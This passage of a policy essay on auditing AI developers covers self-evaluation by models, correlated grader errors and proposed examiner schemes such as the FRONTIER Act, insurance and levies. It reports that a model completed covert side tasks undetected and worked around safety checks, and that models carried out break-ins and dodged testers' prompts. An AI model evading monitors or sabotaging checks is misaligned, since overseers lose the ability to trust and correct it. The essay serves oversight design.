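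Anthropic thought this had not created a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reasoning is circular. The objection is partly right, because a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model helped to build the test. But Anthropic also had evidence from outside experts and from trials with human participants, which did not depend on the model in the same way. Another critique, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, calls most of the card "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision. That is probably an exaggeration, but it describes fairly well how evaluation is changing.

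Deliberate sabotage is the most alarming possibility, and the September card gives some reason to take it seriously. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, and it caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, though it may have missed other cases.

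Ordinary shared mistakes are probably the more common danger. Suppose an AI grader misses one in five transcripts that contain bad behaviour, or ten out of 50. A second grader with the same error rate but independent mistakes would catch about eight of those ten. A second copy of the first grader might miss nearly all of them, because the same things would mislead it. Counting the two copies' clean verdicts as separate opinions would be a mistake, since the second adds little evidence. S&P and Moody's made a similar mistake when their CDO models took the existing ratings of mortgage securities as given.

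For the same reason, a model's favourable review of its developer's report adds little, because the developer trained the model. In the card's interviews about Mythos 5.1's welfare, the model's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

There are still good reasons to use AI graders. They can read far more than people can, which is why METR used one to study the July incident. Human graders at an AI company have a financial stake in it through their salaries and shares, and human assessors also make many mistakes. In April, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes for Claude Mythos Preview and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

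Methods from the older cases could make AI grading more trustworthy. People could recheck a random sample of transcripts, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Testers could also plant known failures, much like the positive control in a toxicity study. If they hid 20 transcripts of bad behaviour among the others and the grader caught only 12, it would probably be missing about 40% of similar cases. Neither method would reliably reveal a flaw in the code that generates the tests, so finding one would still require someone who understands the code.

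### Advantages that outsiders have with AI

Outsiders can examine a released AI model much sooner than they could examine a pesticide file or MCAS. Anyone with an account can question the model, and researchers publish quickly. The British institute released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, whereas the re-examination of the chlorpyrifos rat study came 20 years after the laboratory finished the study.

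This advantage has limits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts from independent testers or passed them to a weaker model to answer. Some evaluators held back their private test questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days. Outsiders also can't test models that a company uses only internally. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model called Model 2.

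Employees of AI companies have spoken out sooner than most insiders did in the older cases. At Boeing, the public learned of employees' worries mostly after 346 people had died. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Neither man revealed hidden test results, but their criticisms can help an overseer decide where to look.

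### Two readings of the precedents

On a hopeful reading, people found out what had gone wrong in all three cases and fixed part of it. Congress now requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, federal agencies had to remove credit ratings from their rules, and Good Laboratory Practice makes invented data easier to catch. AI may be following the same path faster. The July break-ins killed nobody, yet by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

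On a less hopeful reading, the repairs came only after visible harm and depended on evidence from outside the industry. Two aircraft crashes showed that Boeing's assumptions were wrong, and borrowers' defaults did the same for the rating agencies' models. Outside researchers found the missing pesticide studies in another government's records. Industrial Bio-Test is a partial exception, because the FDA noticed inconsistent data when there was no proof that anyone had been hurt.

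The second reading fits the timing of the major repairs better and is more worrying for AI. Hugging Face's security team noticed the July attack, so an outsider had evidence that did not depend on OpenAI. The public learned of the break-ins by Anthropic's models only because Anthropic looked for them and reported what it found. The slow social harms may never produce a single event that prompts anyone to look for them.

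*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) takes this worry further. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI gradually replaces that participation, people could lose influence over these institutions without any sudden takeover. Mistakes would then be harder to correct, and institutions would have less reason to correct them.

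The three precedents can't confirm this forecast, but they show why it matters for evidence. Crash investigators did not rely on Boeing's hazard analysis to learn that an aircraft had crashed. Regulators, journalists and courts may lose some of that independence if they come to depend on a few companies' models to find and interpret evidence about those same companies.

But AI could also help regulators correct errors. A model that flagged missing measurements or odd averages would have greatly helped the officials who reviewed the chlorpyrifos studies. Such a tool could strengthen or weaken an agency, probably depending on whether the agency keeps enough people who can check some of the work without it.

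## Who should choose and pay the examiners of AI companies?

Experience in older industries suggests that AI companies should pay for outside examiners but should not choose them or negotiate their fees. Most American proposals would let the company choose its examiner and negotiate the fee. The proposals differ more in who approves the examiner, who reads its report and what happens when the report is bad.

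### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise adds a deadline to the White House accord, which they signed with the Trump administration in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the end of December, each company is also due to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when an independent board committee should also meet to review compliance.

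Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could commission a thorough review, but it could also meet the task force's deadline by signing a contract for a superficial one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

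### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make examination compulsory. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately. The process would run as follows:

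1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit the tests and methods they plan to use.
2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously.
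4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend work on the model or its use.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

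Several of these rules would have helped in the older cases. Monsanto persuaded the IBT laboratory to soften a conclusion before any regulator saw it, which is harder when the regulator and the company receive the report at the same time. An IVO would have to file a new report within seven days of deciding that a change to a model had invalidated an earlier finding. Boeing had no such deadline when it strengthened MCAS. Federal officials could also demand the unredacted report, whereas the British House of Commons could not get the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

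The bill covers payment in much less detail. Smaller developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework, and they could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The bill has no equivalent rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the IVOs' independence.

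The yearly audit is also a weak test, because a company that promises little in its framework can easily pass. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out two gaps in the bill's coverage. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion but had no revenue would escape the IVO requirement. The Under Secretary could raise the amount of computing power that makes a model count as "frontier" but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

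*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill would block state laws immediately, while a market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this. Suppose the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules on time, after 180 days, and licensed an IVO the same day. A developer could then wait a year before retaining it, and the first report might arrive six months later, two years after the bill became law.

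ARI also complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel for reports from the public, but only to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model. The Under Secretary would have to review incident reports from developers but would not have to review those from the public.

The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on 23 July and was still pending. Even committee approval might not lead to a quick vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

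### Why use private examiners?

Supporters of IVOs argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that detailed rules would be out of date almost as soon as Congress passed them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, compares a similar scheme to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as "the most complete federal framework yet" (Fathom, 2026).

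Expertise is a strong argument for private examiners. The US government's AI testing centre has a small budget and has lost two directors this year, while a private examiner can pay market salaries and recruit from the AI companies.

The argument about competition is weaker. King expects developers to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might also avoid a thorough one, since thorough work takes longer and costs more. In Gujarat, price competition drove some audit fees well below the cost of taking the measurements.

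### Companies that hire their own referees

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, objects that these schemes create a conflict of interest because developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. However, King quotes one of the institute's researchers, Charlie Bullock, calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

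State proposals have the same weakness, and they also offer companies a reward for passing.

| Scheme | Who approves the examiner | Who chooses and pays | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | Nothing binding |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | US Commerce Department | The developer | Required response; possible suspension |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted in 2026) | State consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | Typically the developer | Certification helps the company in court |
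| California's SB 813 (failed in 2026) | State attorney general | Typically the developer | Meeting the standards would have shielded the company from liability |

Connecticut's pilot will run for several years and may provide the first evidence on how licensed IVOs behave. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. California's bill would have made a pass extremely valuable to AI companies, much as an AAA rating was to banks selling securities.

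The FRONTIER Act's main answer to the objection is the threat that an IVO will lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The rule is clever because an IVO can protect itself by recording the problems it finds.

But somebody first has to discover that the IVO was wrong. If a lenient IVO approves a developer whose models carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that five years will pass without one. The IVO could collect its fees throughout and keep its licence. If a catastrophe happened, the bill would protect the IVO from lawsuits over it, except where its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so the IVO would have little of its own money at stake. Some protection is probably necessary,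 since few firms would examine an AI company if one mistake could bankrupt them.

### Would insurers be stricter?

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays if the assessment is wrong. An insurer could inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst.

Insurers may care more about safety than their customers do. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer covering most AI developers would similarly gain from safety research that no single developer would pay for.

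Insurance works best when claims are frequent enough for the insurer to estimate the risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A premium that just covered the expected loss would be $1 billion a year under the high estimate and $10 million under the low one. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate was right, because the chance of such a run is 90% under the high estimate and 99.9% under the low one.

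Insurers are already nervous about much smaller AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the problem to insurers' inability to see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer of a frontier developer could demand better access, but it might instead exclude the risks it could not assess.

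Insurers compete for clients too. One that underpriced the 1-in-100 catastrophe to win a developer's business would have a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years before paying anything. The danger is less severe than with credit ratings, because the insurer eventually bears some of the loss, but only up to the policy's limit. With a $1 billion limit, the insurer would pay 1% of a $100 billion disaster and would have no financial reason to worry about the rest.

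Other schemes change who carries the risk:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them for taking the risk. They lose the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. The money would be there when needed, but investors would have to guess at the same probabilities.
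- **A public scheme.** Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on its effective computing power. Developers could not shop for a lenient insurer. However, if the fee depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size.

Compulsory insurance would also work poorly alongside a liability shield like the one in SB 813. If victims can't sue a certified developer, its insurer has little to lose, and so has little reason to inspect the developer.

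### How much can an audit rule out?

Whoever chooses the examiner, the value of a clean report depends on what the examiner had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers:

- **AAL-1** is the best practice that existed in January 2026. The auditor can rule out some faults in a particular system, but only if the information the company supplied is accurate. They recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
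- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. An auditor could therefore also rule out some failures of management. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take still less for granted, across more of the company.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out deception by the company on any matter large enough to affect the conclusions.

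Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. In its study of the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, METR had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. To reach AAL-4, METR would have needed a way to verify this itself.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from an AI company. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. They call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors but do not recommend one. Their caution seems reasonable, because nobody has tested a payment model on AI audits and the Korean studies of assigned accountants have conflicting findings.

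### Levies, assigned examiners and government tests

With a levy, developers would pay the government, which would pay the examiners. The cost would be small for companies of this size. If five developers split a levy of $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.6% of the minimum yearly spending that brings a developer under the IVO rules. The FRONTIER Act already provides for fees from developers, though only to cover the cost of a register. A levy would stop developers from bargaining down the price of an audit, but they could still pick the most lenient IVO unless someone else chose for them.

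The same money could instead go into a pooled fund that pays randomly assigned examiners. An IVO would no longer lose work by being strict, because a developer could not replace it. Pooled payment and random assignment were part of the package that cut false reports by 80% in Gujarat.

Random assignment would be harder with AI companies than with textile plants. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, and an auditor could learn to measure chimney emissions fairly quickly, but there are only a handful of large AI developers, and an examiner may need months to understand one. Changing examiners often would waste that knowledge and expose the company's secrets to more people. Assigning each IVO for about three years would be a sensible compromise, with the random draw limited to those that had the necessary skills and no conflict of interest.

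When the government does the testing itself, the examiners have no client, but they can come under political pressure instead. The American centre largely stopped publishing its findings in 2026. King would keep the centre out of regulation and fund it well enough to develop testing methods that everyone could share. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre.

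Government testers could also recheck the IVOs' work, which would take fewer people than examining every company from scratch. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require random checks. With perhaps ten IVO reports a year, sampling individual claims would make more sense than sampling whole reports. If five of the 50 claims in a report were false, rechecking ten at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one.

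| Design feature | Known failure it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the examiner | Banks shopping for credit ratings | Mistakes that all examiners share |
| A fixed fee, paid from a levy | Gujarat's audits, too cheap to be real | Lenient examiners, if the company still chooses |
| Unredacted access | The FAA seeing only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment | Evidence that the company never created |
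| A new report when a finding no longer holds | The redesign of MCAS | Changes that the examiner does not notice |
| Random rechecks | Invented or careless results | Tests that are too easy |
| Compulsory insurance | Rating agencies that lost little by being wrong | Losses above the policy's limit |
| Government testing | Examiners who depend on clients | Political pressure and shortages of staff |

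An assigned examiner, paid from a levy and subject to random rechecks, would address more of these failures than any single measure. It would still examine only the harms the law specifies. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would assess catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does. It would not assess the effects of chatbots on users' mental health or of AI on jobs. Insurance would not fill that gap, because an insurer pays only when a victim can trace the harm to the company.

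Missing evidence is a partly separate problem. An IVO with access to a developer's systems could run many of the tests that the developer skipped. It could not easily follow thousands of users for a year, or repeat an expensive training run to find out what caused a dangerous behaviour. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO recommend such work but does not expressly let it order any. EPA, by contrast, can order a company to test a chemical.
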